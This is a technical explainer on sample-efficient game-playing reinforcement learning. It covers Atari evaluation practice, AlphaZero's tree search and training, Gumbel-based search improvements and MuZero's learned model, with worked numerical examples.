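# Sample-Efficient Game-Playing Agents: From AlphaZero and MuZero to EfficientZero

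## Reinforcement learning, Atari and how scores are counted

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers have long tested it on games, which provide a score, can be repeated as often as needed, and have human players to compare against. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had thought play at that level was at least ten years away. DeepMind followed AlphaGo with AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, with the rules of each game programmed in. MuZero (2019) was not given the rules. It learned from play to predict what its moves would lead to, so it could play Atari video games as well as board games. In 2021 researchers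 at Tsinghua University, Berkeley and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute adapted MuZero into EfficientZero, which learns an Atari game from about two hours of play and, averaged over 26 games, outscored a professional human tester.

Earlier programs needed far more than two hours of play. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, the paper that introduced EfficientZero, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) count 21 million training games for AlphaZero, which would take a professional playing five games a day 11,500 years. The improvement is in sample efficiency (or data efficiency), which is how well an agent performs after a fixed amount of experience, or how little experience it needs to reach a fixed performance.

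### Rewards, policies and values

In the standard setup, an agent (the program that plays) interacts with an environment (the game). The agent receives an observation, which on Atari is an image of the screen, and chooses an action, such as pushing the joystick left. The game then returns a new observation and a reward, which on Atari is the change in the score. Each such exchange is an environment step, and one playthrough, from the opening screen to game over, is an episode. Much of the difficulty comes from delay, because feedback on an action may arrive only after many thousands of steps, as Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues point out in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, the 2015 paper on the Atari-playing agent DQN (deep Q-network).

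The agent's rule for acting is its policy, which gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy, with later rewards counted slightly less:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, each $r$ is a reward, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible futures, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1. Mnih and colleagues used 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ as much as an immediate one. Since 100 steps of Atari last under seven seconds, the agent's horizon is fairly short. The final score is not discounted, but Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, note that agents generally get higher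 undiscounted scores when they learn from discounted rewards, because discounting gives them a reason to score sooner.

The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the policy afterwards.

### Training on stored play

No table of correct values exists for an agent to learn from, so the training targets have to come out of its own play. The definition of value suggests how to get them. Cut the long sum after $n$ rewards. Every term past the cut contains the factor $\gamma^n$, and once that factor comes out, what remains is just the value of the situation $n$ steps later:

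$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})\right]$$

Now put the $n$ rewards that actually occurred in place of the average, and the network's current estimate $v_{t+n}$ in place of the true value at the end. That gives the n-step target:

$$z_t = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^n v_{t+n}$$

Suppose the discount is 0.99, the next three rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and the network estimates the value of the situation after them as 2. The three-step target is $0 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 1 + 0.99^3 \times 2 = 0.980 + 1.941$, or about 2.92. If the network had valued the starting situation at 2.5, training would raise that estimate slightly. With $n = 1$, the reward would take several rounds of updating to affect the starting estimate, because its effect spreads back only one step per round. This is why longer targets tend to speed up learning.

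Most agents keep past steps in a replay buffer, a store of observations, actions and rewards, and train on random samples from it. Mnih and colleagues kept the latest million steps for DQN. Random sampling breaks up the strong correlation between neighbouring moments of a game. The buffer also lets the agent train on each step more than once. DQN drew 32 stored steps for every four new ones, so it trained on each about eight times. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that DQN's performance deteriorated severely without the buffer.

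The rewards in the buffer came from earlier versions of the agent's policy, so they can produce misleading targets for the current one. Suppose the worked example describes a rally in Pong, the table-tennis game. If the current policy would return the ball and win the point, 2.92 is a fair target. But if the stored sequence dates from an hour ago, when a weaker policy missed the ball, the recorded rewards are 0, 0 and −1. With the same estimate of 2 at the end, the target is 0.96. Training on it would lower the estimated value of a good position because of a mistake the agent no longer makes. Researchers call learning about one policy from the actions of another "off-policy" learning.

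DQN largely avoids this problem because it learns action values with $n = 1$. Its target includes only one stored action, the one whose value it is learning, and assumes the best available action from the next step on. Longer targets include more of the old policy's choices. Ye and colleagues note that people usually ignore the problem when data is plentiful, because a buffer full of recent play comes from a policy close enough to the current one. An agent with only two hours of experience in total cannot ignore it. Longer targets also have another drawback. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier theoretical work showing that a larger $n$ gives faster convergence but a larger error in the agent's final values.

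### Learning with and without a model

DQN is model-free, meaning that it learns the value of each action directly from samples of play, without predicting what the game will do next. A model-based agent also has a model, either learned or supplied by its programmers, that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and an action. An agent that knows action values can act without a model by picking the action with the highest value, but an agent that knows only state values needs a model to tell which state each action leads to. A model also lets the agent compare several possible futures before acting. The agent may need less real play too, since it can practise inside the model.

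The obvious way to learn a model of a video game is to predict the next screen, but this takes a lot of computation. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) took this approach with an agent called SimPLe. Even at half resolution, each predicted image had 8,400 pixels, nearly all of them background, while a game of Pong depends on a ball a few pixels across. Training the network to reduce an error summed over all pixels therefore mostly improves its predictions of the background. Kaiser and colleagues found it crucial to clip the error so that a pixel stopped counting once the network gave its correct colour value a probability above about 97%. Small errors also compound when the model predicts from its own predictions, so they restarted the simulated game about every 50 steps. Training used 15.2 million simulated steps in addition to about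 100,000 real ones.

### Frames, steps and DQN's 925 hours

Researchers access Atari games through the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a program play games written for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced it as a platform for evaluating general agents, which can handle many games without instructions specific to any of them. Machado and colleagues note another advantage, that experimenters could not tailor the games to their own methods because other people had designed them for human players.

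The console draws 60 frames a second. Agents normally choose an action every fourth frame, and the software repeats it in between, so one environment step covers four frames and the agent makes 15 decisions a second. A single image does not show which way a ball is moving, so the usual observation is a stack of the last four images. Frames and steps are often confused. Mnih and colleagues wrote that they trained for 50 million frames, "around 38 days" of play, but 50 million frames at 60 a second is under ten days. The 38 days would be correct for 50 million steps, or 200 million frames.

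The original software is also fully deterministic. Every game starts in the same state, and the same actions always produce the same result, so an agent can in principle score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. To counter this, Machado and colleagues recommended "sticky actions", where the software sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent has just chosen, but not every later experiment uses them.

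DQN is the historical reference point for the rest of this report. Mnih and colleagues ran one algorithm with the same settings on 49 games, training a new network for each, and it reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. It trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 925 hours of play. One later result used 100 billion frames, which *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) converts to 52.7 years. The 200-million-frame budget is still used for full-length runs, for instance in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026).

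### The rules of Atari 100k

Kaiser and colleagues set a far tighter limit, and the benchmark that grew out of their paper is Atari 100k. The agent gets 100,000 environment steps in each of 26 games, or 400,000 frames, and starts from scratch each time. At 60 frames a second that is 111 minutes, one five-hundredth of DQN's budget. (SimPLe itself used 102,400 steps, or 114 minutes.)

The cap applies only to real play, so an agent may use any amount of computation on simulated games or repeated passes over its buffer. Kaiser and colleagues chose the 26 games from those that existing model-free methods could solve, and for the final list kept those where SimPLe or Rainbow, a strong descendant of DQN, did better than random play within 100,000 steps. Montezuma's Revenge, which Mnih and colleagues singled out as a major challenge for every method of their day, is not on the list. The benchmark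 therefore measures how fast an agent learns games already known to be learnable, and a high average on it is little evidence of how the agent would do on the hardest games.

### From raw points to one number

Points in one game mean nothing in another, so researchers rescale them. The human-normalised score sets random play at 0 and the human tester at 1, or 100%:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

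The human score in the DQN paper was the tester's average over about 20 episodes of up to five minutes each, after about two hours of practice on the game. The table applies the formula to three invented results, using the random and human reference scores listed in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

| Game | Random | Human | Agent (invented) | Normalised score |
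|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 300 | 10.36 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

The scale has no upper limit, and in some games the tester's score is close to that of random play. A good Breakout agent can score above 1,000%, while an agent that has barely begun to learn Private Eye scores near zero. The choice of average can therefore change which method looks best.

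The mean takes the average score in each game and averages across games, so a very high score in one game, such as Breakout, can raise it a lot. The median is the score of the middle game, regardless of how far the other scores are from it. Ye and colleagues, for example, put DQN's mean at 220% and its median at 96%. The interquartile mean (IQM) is a compromise that pools every run of every game, drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, and averages the rest. With ten runs on each of 26 games, it is the average of the middle 130 of 260 scores.

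Suppose an agent scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.5 and 12 on eight games, where 1 is human level. Its mean score is 1.96, though it beats the human on only two games. Its median is 0.5 and its interquartile mean (IQM) is 0.53. If it scored 0 on its three worst games, the median would stay the same and the IQM would drop to 0.48.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, showed how much this matters on Atari 100k. They ran five published methods 100 times each on all 26 games, then repeatedly drew small sets of three to twenty runs, as many as a typical paper would have had. The medians varied widely from draw to draw. One method with a lower published median than another may have been the better one, and estimating a median precisely took roughly 50 to 100 runs, far more than most groups can do. Some papers had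 also reported an agent's best score during training, while others reported its score at the end, and on this benchmark the difference between those two conventions was larger than the difference between the methods. Agarwal and colleagues recommended the IQM with a confidence interval, since it gives a stable estimate with far fewer runs, and many papers have followed them. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) gives the usual reason, that easy games such as Breakout, Boxing and Krull would otherwise inflate the mean.

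The IQM has a weakness too, because it ignores the worst quarter of runs and so doesn't show whether an agent learned anything in them. To account for such failures, Agarwal and colleagues proposed the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of 1, with anything above 1 counted as 1. When they applied it to agents trained on the full 200 million frames, the ranking of the methods changed. Newer agents typically had higher average scores, but seemed to do worse on the games where they were still below human level.

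## Search as a way to improve a policy: AlphaZero and known rules

The rules of a board game determine exactly which position follows from each move, so a program can use them to look ahead without learning a model of the game. AlphaZero chooses its moves this way, and it also uses the results as training targets for the network that guides the search.

DeepMind reached this design in stages. AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, first learned from databases of human games. AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) learned only from self-play, games in which the program plays both sides. According to McAllester's lecture slides *AlphaZero Results* (2020), it played 4.9 million games in three days and could then beat the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo 100–0. It turned every Go position into eight training examples by rotating and reflecting the board, which does not work in chess because pawns only move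 forward. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a single algorithm that omits this step and plays Go, chess and shogi with almost no tuning for the individual game.

### How the search works

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability for every possible move, plus a value. Researchers call the probabilities priors because they come before any search. The value is the expected result of the game, where a loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1.

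Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree of possible continuations with the current position at its root. The name comes from older programs, which evaluated a position by playing random games from it to the end. AlphaZero uses its network's value estimate instead. For each move $a$ from each position $s$ in the tree, the search stores the prior $P(s,a)$, the number of visits $N(s,a)$, and the mean value $Q(s,a)$ of the positions it has reached through that move. Each simulation goes from the root down to a new position, called a leaf, and back up. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move it played in training.

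A simulation begins with selection. Starting at the root, the program keeps following the move with the highest score until it reaches a position it has not evaluated yet:

$$\text{score}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

The sum runs over all moves $b$ from the position, so it is the total number of visits so far. $Q$ is the search's current estimate of the move's value, and the rest is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. The bonus shrinks each time the search visits the move and grows slowly while it visits others, so the search eventually returns to a neglected move. The exploration constant $c$ sets the size of the bonus. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula in which $c$ starts at 1.25 and rises with the number of visits, reaching only 1.29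 after 800 simulations.

Suppose a position has two moves. Move A has a prior of 0.8, a mean value of 0.5 and 10 visits, and move B has a prior of 0.2, a mean value of 0.6 and 2 visits. (For this formula the values run from 0 to 1.) The scores are

$$A:\; 0.5 + 1.25 \times 0.8 \times \frac{\sqrt{12}}{11} \approx 0.815 \qquad\quad B:\; 0.6 + 1.25 \times 0.2 \times \frac{\sqrt{12}}{3} \approx 0.889$$

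so the search goes to B, although the network gave A four times the probability.

In the next stage, expansion, the program works out the new position from the rules, runs the network on it once, and adds it to the tree with its priors, setting those of illegal moves to zero. If the game has ended, the program uses the actual result instead of the network's value. AlphaZero therefore needs the rules to determine which position a move leads to, which moves are legal, and when the game has ended. MuZero uses a learned model for all three instead.

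In the last stage, backup, the leaf's value $v$ travels back up the path. Each move on the way gains a visit, and its mean value becomes

$$Q \leftarrow \frac{N \cdot Q + v}{N + 1}$$

with the value reversed at every other level, since a good position for one player is a bad one for the other. If the simulation through B ends in a leaf worth 0.3, B's mean falls to $(2 \times 0.6 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5$. The scores are now 0.828 for A and 0.725 for B, and the next simulation goes to A.

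Traditional chess engines use alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and gives each position the value of its best line instead of an average. Silver and colleagues suggested that averaging suits a neural network better because the network's errors tend to cancel out over many leaves, whereas in alpha-beta search one badly overrated leaf can determine which move is chosen. But averaging turned out not to be essential, since the top classical chess engines soon adopted neural networks as well, as Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) note in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*.

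### Training the network on its own search

After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts at the root into a policy $\pi$. If A has 500 of the 800 visits and B has 300, then $\pi$ is 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B. In self-play the program draws its move at random from these probabilities, which gives it varied games to learn from. During training it also adds random noise to the priors at the root, so that the search sometimes tries moves to which the network gives a very low prior. In matches it plays the most visited move.

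When the game ends, the result $z$ (−1, 0 or +1) applies to every position in it. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a) + w\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities $p$ equal the search policy $\pi$. With priors of 0.8 and 0.2 and the search policy above, the second term is 0.743. It would fall to 0.662 if the priors matched the search policy, so training raises B's prior from 0.2 towards 0.375. The third term, with a small weight $w$, discourages large parameters.

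AlphaZero's value target is the final result of the game and includes none of the network's own estimates, so errors in those estimates cannot feed back into it. But the target is noisy. If a player blunders on move 150 and loses, all 149 earlier positions count as losses for that player, including the good ones. Averaging out this noise takes many games.

Each round of training gives the next search better priors and values to start from, so the program plays stronger games. AlphaZero continually updates a single network and always plays with the latest version. AlphaGo Zero switched to a new network only after the new one won 55% of its games against the old one. Without that check, AlphaZero can train towards a worse policy if the search fails to improve on the priors.

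### When search improves a policy

Improvement has an exact meaning here. Let $q(a)$ be the true value of move $a$. Search improves the policy at a position if playing from the search policy earns at least as much on average as playing from the priors:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) \;\ge\; \sum_a p(a)\,q(a)$$

DeepMind's engineers had put the selection formula together by hand, and it was not obvious why visit counts should pass this test. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the visit counts approximate the solution of a well-defined problem, which is to find the policy $y$ that maximises

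$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda\,\text{KL}(p, y), \qquad \lambda = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|\mathcal{A}| + N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of simulations, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of moves, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $y$ is from the priors. The best policy therefore favors moves with high search values while staying close to the priors. As $N$ grows, $\lambda$ shrinks and the values count for more.

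In the two-move example, $\lambda$ is about 0.31 after 12 simulations, and the exact solution gives B a probability of 26%. Grill and colleagues count one extra visit per move to avoid dividing by zero, so B's share of the visits is 3 out of 14, or 21%. That is below its probability in the exact solution, and the selection formula picks B next. They proved that the formula never picks a move whose share of visits is above its probability in the exact solution. If the two values stayed at 0.5 and 0.6 for 800 simulations, $\lambda$ would drop to about 0.045 and B's probability in the exact solution would rise to just over two thirds.

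By the search's own values, the exact solution cannot be worse than the priors. The priors are a candidate for $y$ with a penalty of zero, so any candidate that beats them on the whole formula must also have a higher average value. Visit counts have this property only to the extent that they approximate the exact solution, which they do poorly with few simulations. With five simulations on an Atari game with 18 actions, at least 13 actions get no visits. If the search finds an excellent leaf late, the mean value changes but the visit counts barely do.

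Grill and colleagues therefore replaced the visit counts with the exact solution in a scaled-down MuZero, which uses the same search, and compared the two versions on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The new version was only marginally better with 50 simulations per move, but with 5 it learned much faster and reached a much higher score. The original needed about 24 simulations to match it. Most of the gain at 5 simulations came from using the exact solution as the training target. They had tuned the settings for the original MuZero on this game, so the comparison did not favour their version.

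### The Gumbel method

Danihelka and colleagues give a small example of a search that makes a policy worse. A position has three moves with true values 0, 0 and 1, and priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling a move from the priors earns 0.2 on average. If the program instead uses two simulations to evaluate the two moves with the highest priors and plays the better one, it earns 0. Both evaluations are correct, but the program never examines the third move. The noise that AlphaZero adds to the priors at the root would sometimes lead the search to examine that move, but it can also distort priors that were already right.

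Their solution builds on a known way of sampling from a policy, which draws a random number for each move from the Gumbel distribution, adds the logarithm of the move's prior, and takes the move with the highest total. This selects each move with exactly its prior probability. Taking the $n$ highest totals instead gives $n$ different moves to search. After the search, the program adds to each total a bonus that increases with the value the search found for that move, and plays the move with the highest new total.

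The move with the highest total before the search, X, is the one the policy would have played by itself, and it is always among the moves searched. If the program plays another move Y, then Y started with a lower total, so it must have a higher value than X. The move played is therefore at least as good as X whatever the random numbers were, so the average result is at least as good as that of the priors. The proof works for any number of simulations. In the three-move example, the good move is among the two searched 49% of the time, so the program can average up to 0.49, compared with 0.2 for the priors.

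When the program has more simulations than moves to examine, it divides the simulations among the moves by a procedure called sequential halving. With 200 simulations it might start with 16 moves, divide 50 simulations equally among them, drop the worse half, spend 50 on the remaining eight, and continue until one move is left. AlphaZero's selection formula comes from a theory in which the result of every try counts, as it does for a gambler who pays for each pull of a slot machine. At the root of a search only the final choice matters, so simulating bad moves does no harm if it helps to identify the best one.

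The training target also changes, because visit counts for two moves contain very little information. The Gumbel method calculates the target from the priors and the values found by search. It gives unvisited moves an estimate of the position's overall value, so that training neither favours nor penalises them.

Danihelka and colleagues tested this with MuZero on 9×9 Go. The original failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. On Ms. Pac-Man, the original failed with four or fewer. With 400 simulations on full-size Go and chess, the Gumbel version did at least as well as the original, but without a large lead. The method mainly reduces the computation per move, which does not necessarily reduce the number of games an agent needs.

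The guarantee depends on correct values. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which builds on the method, lists reliable value estimates and correct backups among its assumptions. If the network in the three-move example wrongly valued the moves at 1, 0 and 0, the search would steer the program towards a worthless move, and the program would earn less than 0.2. The network's values are least reliable early in training, when it has seen few games.

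### Strength in chess, shogi and Go

In a 100-game match reported in the 2017 preprint, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the champion chess engine of 2016, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Each side had one minute per move, and Stockfish had one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. The Chessprogramming wiki records criticism of the playing conditions and a possible hardware advantage for AlphaZero.

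The journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018), addressed much of this. It gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and ran Stockfish on 44 processor cores. Over 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. That is 57% of the points, but top-level chess produces so many draws that even a clear difference in strength gives a small margin. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of opening moves. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 champion program.

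In Go, AlphaZero won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero after both had trained for 700,000 steps. AlphaGo Zero was eventually trained for 3.1 million steps, so this was not its strongest version. None of these matches involved a human player, so the claim that AlphaZero is superhuman rests on its wins against programs that were already stronger than human champions.

AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 60 million. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it examined roughly one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did. Plaat finds AlphaZero's generality more surprising than its strength, because the conventional approach of building a separate program for each game had worked well for chess and shogi.

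### Counting the games

The two versions of the AlphaZero paper give different figures for its Go training. The preprint reports 21 million games in 34 hours and the journal version 140 million in 13 days, while the figures for chess and shogi are the same in both. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a post to a computer Go mailing list, asked whether the change was a typing error. A new training run is more likely, because the learning curve for Go also changed. AlphaZero overtook the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo after 165,000 training steps in the preprint and after 74,000 in the journal version.

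| Game | Training games | Training time | Years at five games a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 24,100 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 13,200 |
| Go (preprint) | 21 million | 34 hours | 11,500 |
| Go (journal) | 140 million | 13 days | 76,700 |

Ye and colleagues' figure of 11,500 years is the number of Go games in the AlphaZero preprint divided by five games a day and 365 days a year. The journal version's count would make it nearly seven times as long. Both counts cover the whole training run, which continued well past the level of the best humans. In the journal version, AlphaZero took 30 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. If it produced games at a steady rate, it had played around 14 million by then, which would take a human more than 7,000 years at five games a day. AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games would take about 2,700 years.

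Counting only finished games also leaves out the positions simulated during search. A 200-move Go game with 800 simulations per move involves up to 160,000 simulated positions, all computed with the real rules. On Atari 100k, an agent that looked ahead by running the real game would have to count every simulated step towards its limit.

AlphaZero also made little use of each game. It trained for 700,000 steps on batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions in total. That is roughly 137 positions per Go game in the preprint and 20 in the journal version. With games of around 200 moves, AlphaZero never trained on most of the positions it played in the journal version, whereas DQN trained on each of its stored steps about eight times.

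## MuZero: planning with a model learned from play

A program that computes the result of any move is easy to write for chess or Go, but most tasks have no such program, and the complete rules of an Atari game exist only in the game itself. MuZero keeps AlphaZero's search but replaces the rules inside it with a neural network trained on MuZero's own play.

### What "without the rules" means

Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced nearly everything that AlphaZero's search takes from the rules with predictions from the network.

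| Inside the search | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Next position | The rules determine it | The network predicts a hidden state |
| Legal moves | The rules rule out illegal moves in every position | The rules do this only in the current position; deeper in the tree, nothing does |
| End of the game | The search stops and uses the actual result | The search continues and uses the network's value |

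MuZero does not need a list of legal moves below the root of its search tree because its network trains only on moves that occurred in real games and quickly learns to give all others almost no probability. The search can also continue past a checkmate into positions that do not exist. To handle this, Schrittwieser and colleagues treated a finished game during training as a state that repeats forever, which teaches the network to keep predicting the same final result.

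Outside the search, MuZero still depends on the rules. It plays its training games on ordinary game software, which carries out each move, lists the legal moves and reports the result. Turn-taking between two players is also built into the search. The inputs reflect some knowledge of the games too. In chess, the network receives the last 100 positions, compared with eight for AlphaZero, because a long stretch without a capture or pawn move can end the game in a draw. On Atari, MuZero receives only the screen, the changes in score and the available joystick actions.

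### The three functions

MuZero's model has three parts that are trained together. The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a hidden state, a list of numbers the network uses to represent the situation. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each action and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

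$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad\quad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad\quad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

Here $o_1$ to $o_t$ are the observations, and $k$ is the number of imagined steps, so $s^0$ represents the present and $s^3$ the situation after three imagined actions.

On Atari, $h$ receives the last 32 screens in colour, at 96 × 96 pixels, along with the last 32 actions, which it needs because an action does not always change the picture. From these 1.2 million numbers it produces a hidden state of 9,216 numbers, arranged as 256 grids of 6 × 6. MuZero gains because this hidden state only has to contain whatever helps to predict rewards, values and the policy, and not a picture of the screen. The gain does not come from having less to predict, since the hidden state is slightly larger than the 8,400 pixels SimPLe predicted for each step.

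To choose an action, MuZero runs $h$ once on the real observations. It then searches by selection, expansion and backup, as AlphaZero does, but expands a leaf by calling $g$ and then $f$. It stores each new hidden state and reward in the tree, so a simulation needs only one call to $g$ and one to $f$, however deep it goes. The search uses no real observations after the root, so the model's errors can compound, as SimPLe's did.

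Atari games award points during play, so the backup has to include them. Suppose a simulation takes two actions, the model predicts rewards of 0 and then 1, and the leaf has a value of 2. With MuZero's discount of 0.997, the return is $1 + 0.997 \times 2 = 2.994$ from the second action and $0 + 0.997 \times 2.994 = 2.985$ from the first. This discount is higher than DQN's, so distant rewards have more weight. A reward 100 steps away counts for 0.74 of an immediate one in MuZero, compared with 0.37 in DQN.

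### Values without an upper limit

The selection formula adds an action's value to an exploration bonus, which only works if the two are of similar size. In board games they are, because the values lie between 0 and 1. On Atari an action may be worth 3 points or 30,000, and next to 30,000 the bonus would have no effect. Dividing by the highest possible score would fix this, but the programmers would have to know that score for every game. MuZero instead records the lowest and highest values found anywhere in the current tree and rescales:

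$$\bar{Q}(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}}$$

If the values in the tree run from 200 to 240, an action worth 230 gets 0.75 and one worth 236 gets 0.9. The drawback is that the scale depends on the tree. If the values run only from 200.0 to 200.1, the formula stretches that difference over the range from 0 to 1, even if it is noise in the network's estimates.

The network's outputs need rescaling too, because training on errors of thousands of points in one game and fractions of a point in another is unstable. MuZero therefore compresses every reward and value $x$ with

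$$T(x) = \text{sign}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x|+1} - 1\right) + 0.001\,x$$

which turns 100 into 9.15 and 10,000 into 109. The network outputs a probability for each whole number from −300 to 300, and the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities, is its prediction. A compressed target of 3.7 becomes a probability of 0.7 on the number 4 and 0.3 on the number 3. The scale covers returns up to about 58,700 points, and the program reverses the compression before it uses a prediction in the search.

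### One training example, step by step

Training starts from a moment $t$ in the replay buffer. The representation function receives the observations up to $t$. The dynamics function then receives the next five actions the agent took, one at a time, without the observations that followed them. Researchers call this unrolling the model for five steps. Together, the two functions produce six hidden states, $s^0$ to $s^5$, and the buffer contains targets for the predictions made from each state.

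Below, $a_{t+1}$ is the action the agent chose at time $t$, $u_{t+1}$ is the reward it received for that action, and $r$ is a reward the model predicts.

| Step | Source of the hidden state | Reward target | Policy target | Value target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $h$, from real observations | none | $\pi_t$ | $z_t$ |
| 1 | $g$, with action $a_{t+1}$ | $u_{t+1}$ | $\pi_{t+1}$ | $z_{t+1}$ |
| 2 | $g$, with action $a_{t+2}$ | $u_{t+2}$ | $\pi_{t+2}$ | $z_{t+2}$ |
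| 3 | $g$, with action $a_{t+3}$ | $u_{t+3}$ | $\pi_{t+3}$ | $z_{t+3}$ |
| 4 | $g$, with action $a_{t+4}$ | $u_{t+4}$ | $\pi_{t+4}$ | $z_{t+4}$ |
| 5 | $g$, with action $a_{t+5}$ | $u_{t+5}$ | $\pi_{t+5}$ | $z_{t+5}$ |

The reward target is the observed change in score. The policy target $\pi$ comes from the visit counts of the search the agent ran at that step of the game. The value target $z$ is the n-step target with $n = 10$, except that it ends with the value the search found for the situation ten steps later, which is usually a better estimate than the network's output without search. Since $z_{t+5}$ extends ten steps beyond step $t+5$, a single example draws on 15 steps of play, or one second of the game.

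Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of all three functions to reduce the total error. In the journal version, Schrittwieser and colleagues write it as

$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{5} l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) + \sum_{k=0}^{5} l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \sum_{k=1}^{5} l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + w\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The three sums cover six policies, six values and five rewards, and the last term discourages large parameters, as in AlphaZero. The reward sum starts at 1 because the model has not received an action at step 0. On Atari, all three errors are cross-entropies, like AlphaZero's policy term. In board games, the value target and its error are the same as AlphaZero's, and there is no reward term.

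Suppose the ball in Breakout will hit a brick at step 4. For $g$ to predict that reward, the hidden state must still encode the ball's position and speed after three imagined steps, so $h$ must encode them in $s^0$. If the prediction is wrong, the gradient passes back through every application of $g$ to $h$ and updates both. The gradients from all five steps add up in $g$, so Schrittwieser and colleagues scale them down to keep its updates from growing with the unroll length.

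Each training example includes only the actions the agent took, so the model has to predict the results of other actions by generalising from similar moments when the agent did choose them. On Atari, MuZero samples moments more often when the search's value was further from the n-step return that followed.

### Results on board games and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its network had 16 residual blocks (the repeated units that make up most of the network), compared with AlphaZero's 20, so it used less computation for each position in the tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may store the results of earlier computation, which each further call to $g$ can build on. Both programs ran 800 simulations per move, which takes about a tenth of a second, so the comparison does not cover long time controls like those in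 AlphaZero's games against Stockfish. Training still took a lot of computation, with 1,000 of Google's TPU chips generating games and 16 training the network for each board game.

On Atari, MuZero trained on 20 billion frames per game, about ten and a half years of continuous play, which took 12 hours with many games running in parallel. Over all 57 games, its median human-normalised score was 2,041% and its mean was 4,999%. The previous record holder, the model-free agent R2D2, had a median of 1,921% and a mean of 4,025% after 37.5 billion frames. MuZero's lead in the median was small, but it scored higher than R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games and used about half as many frames. MuZero Reanalyse, a variant that reuses stored play for more training, reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames, the same number DQN used.

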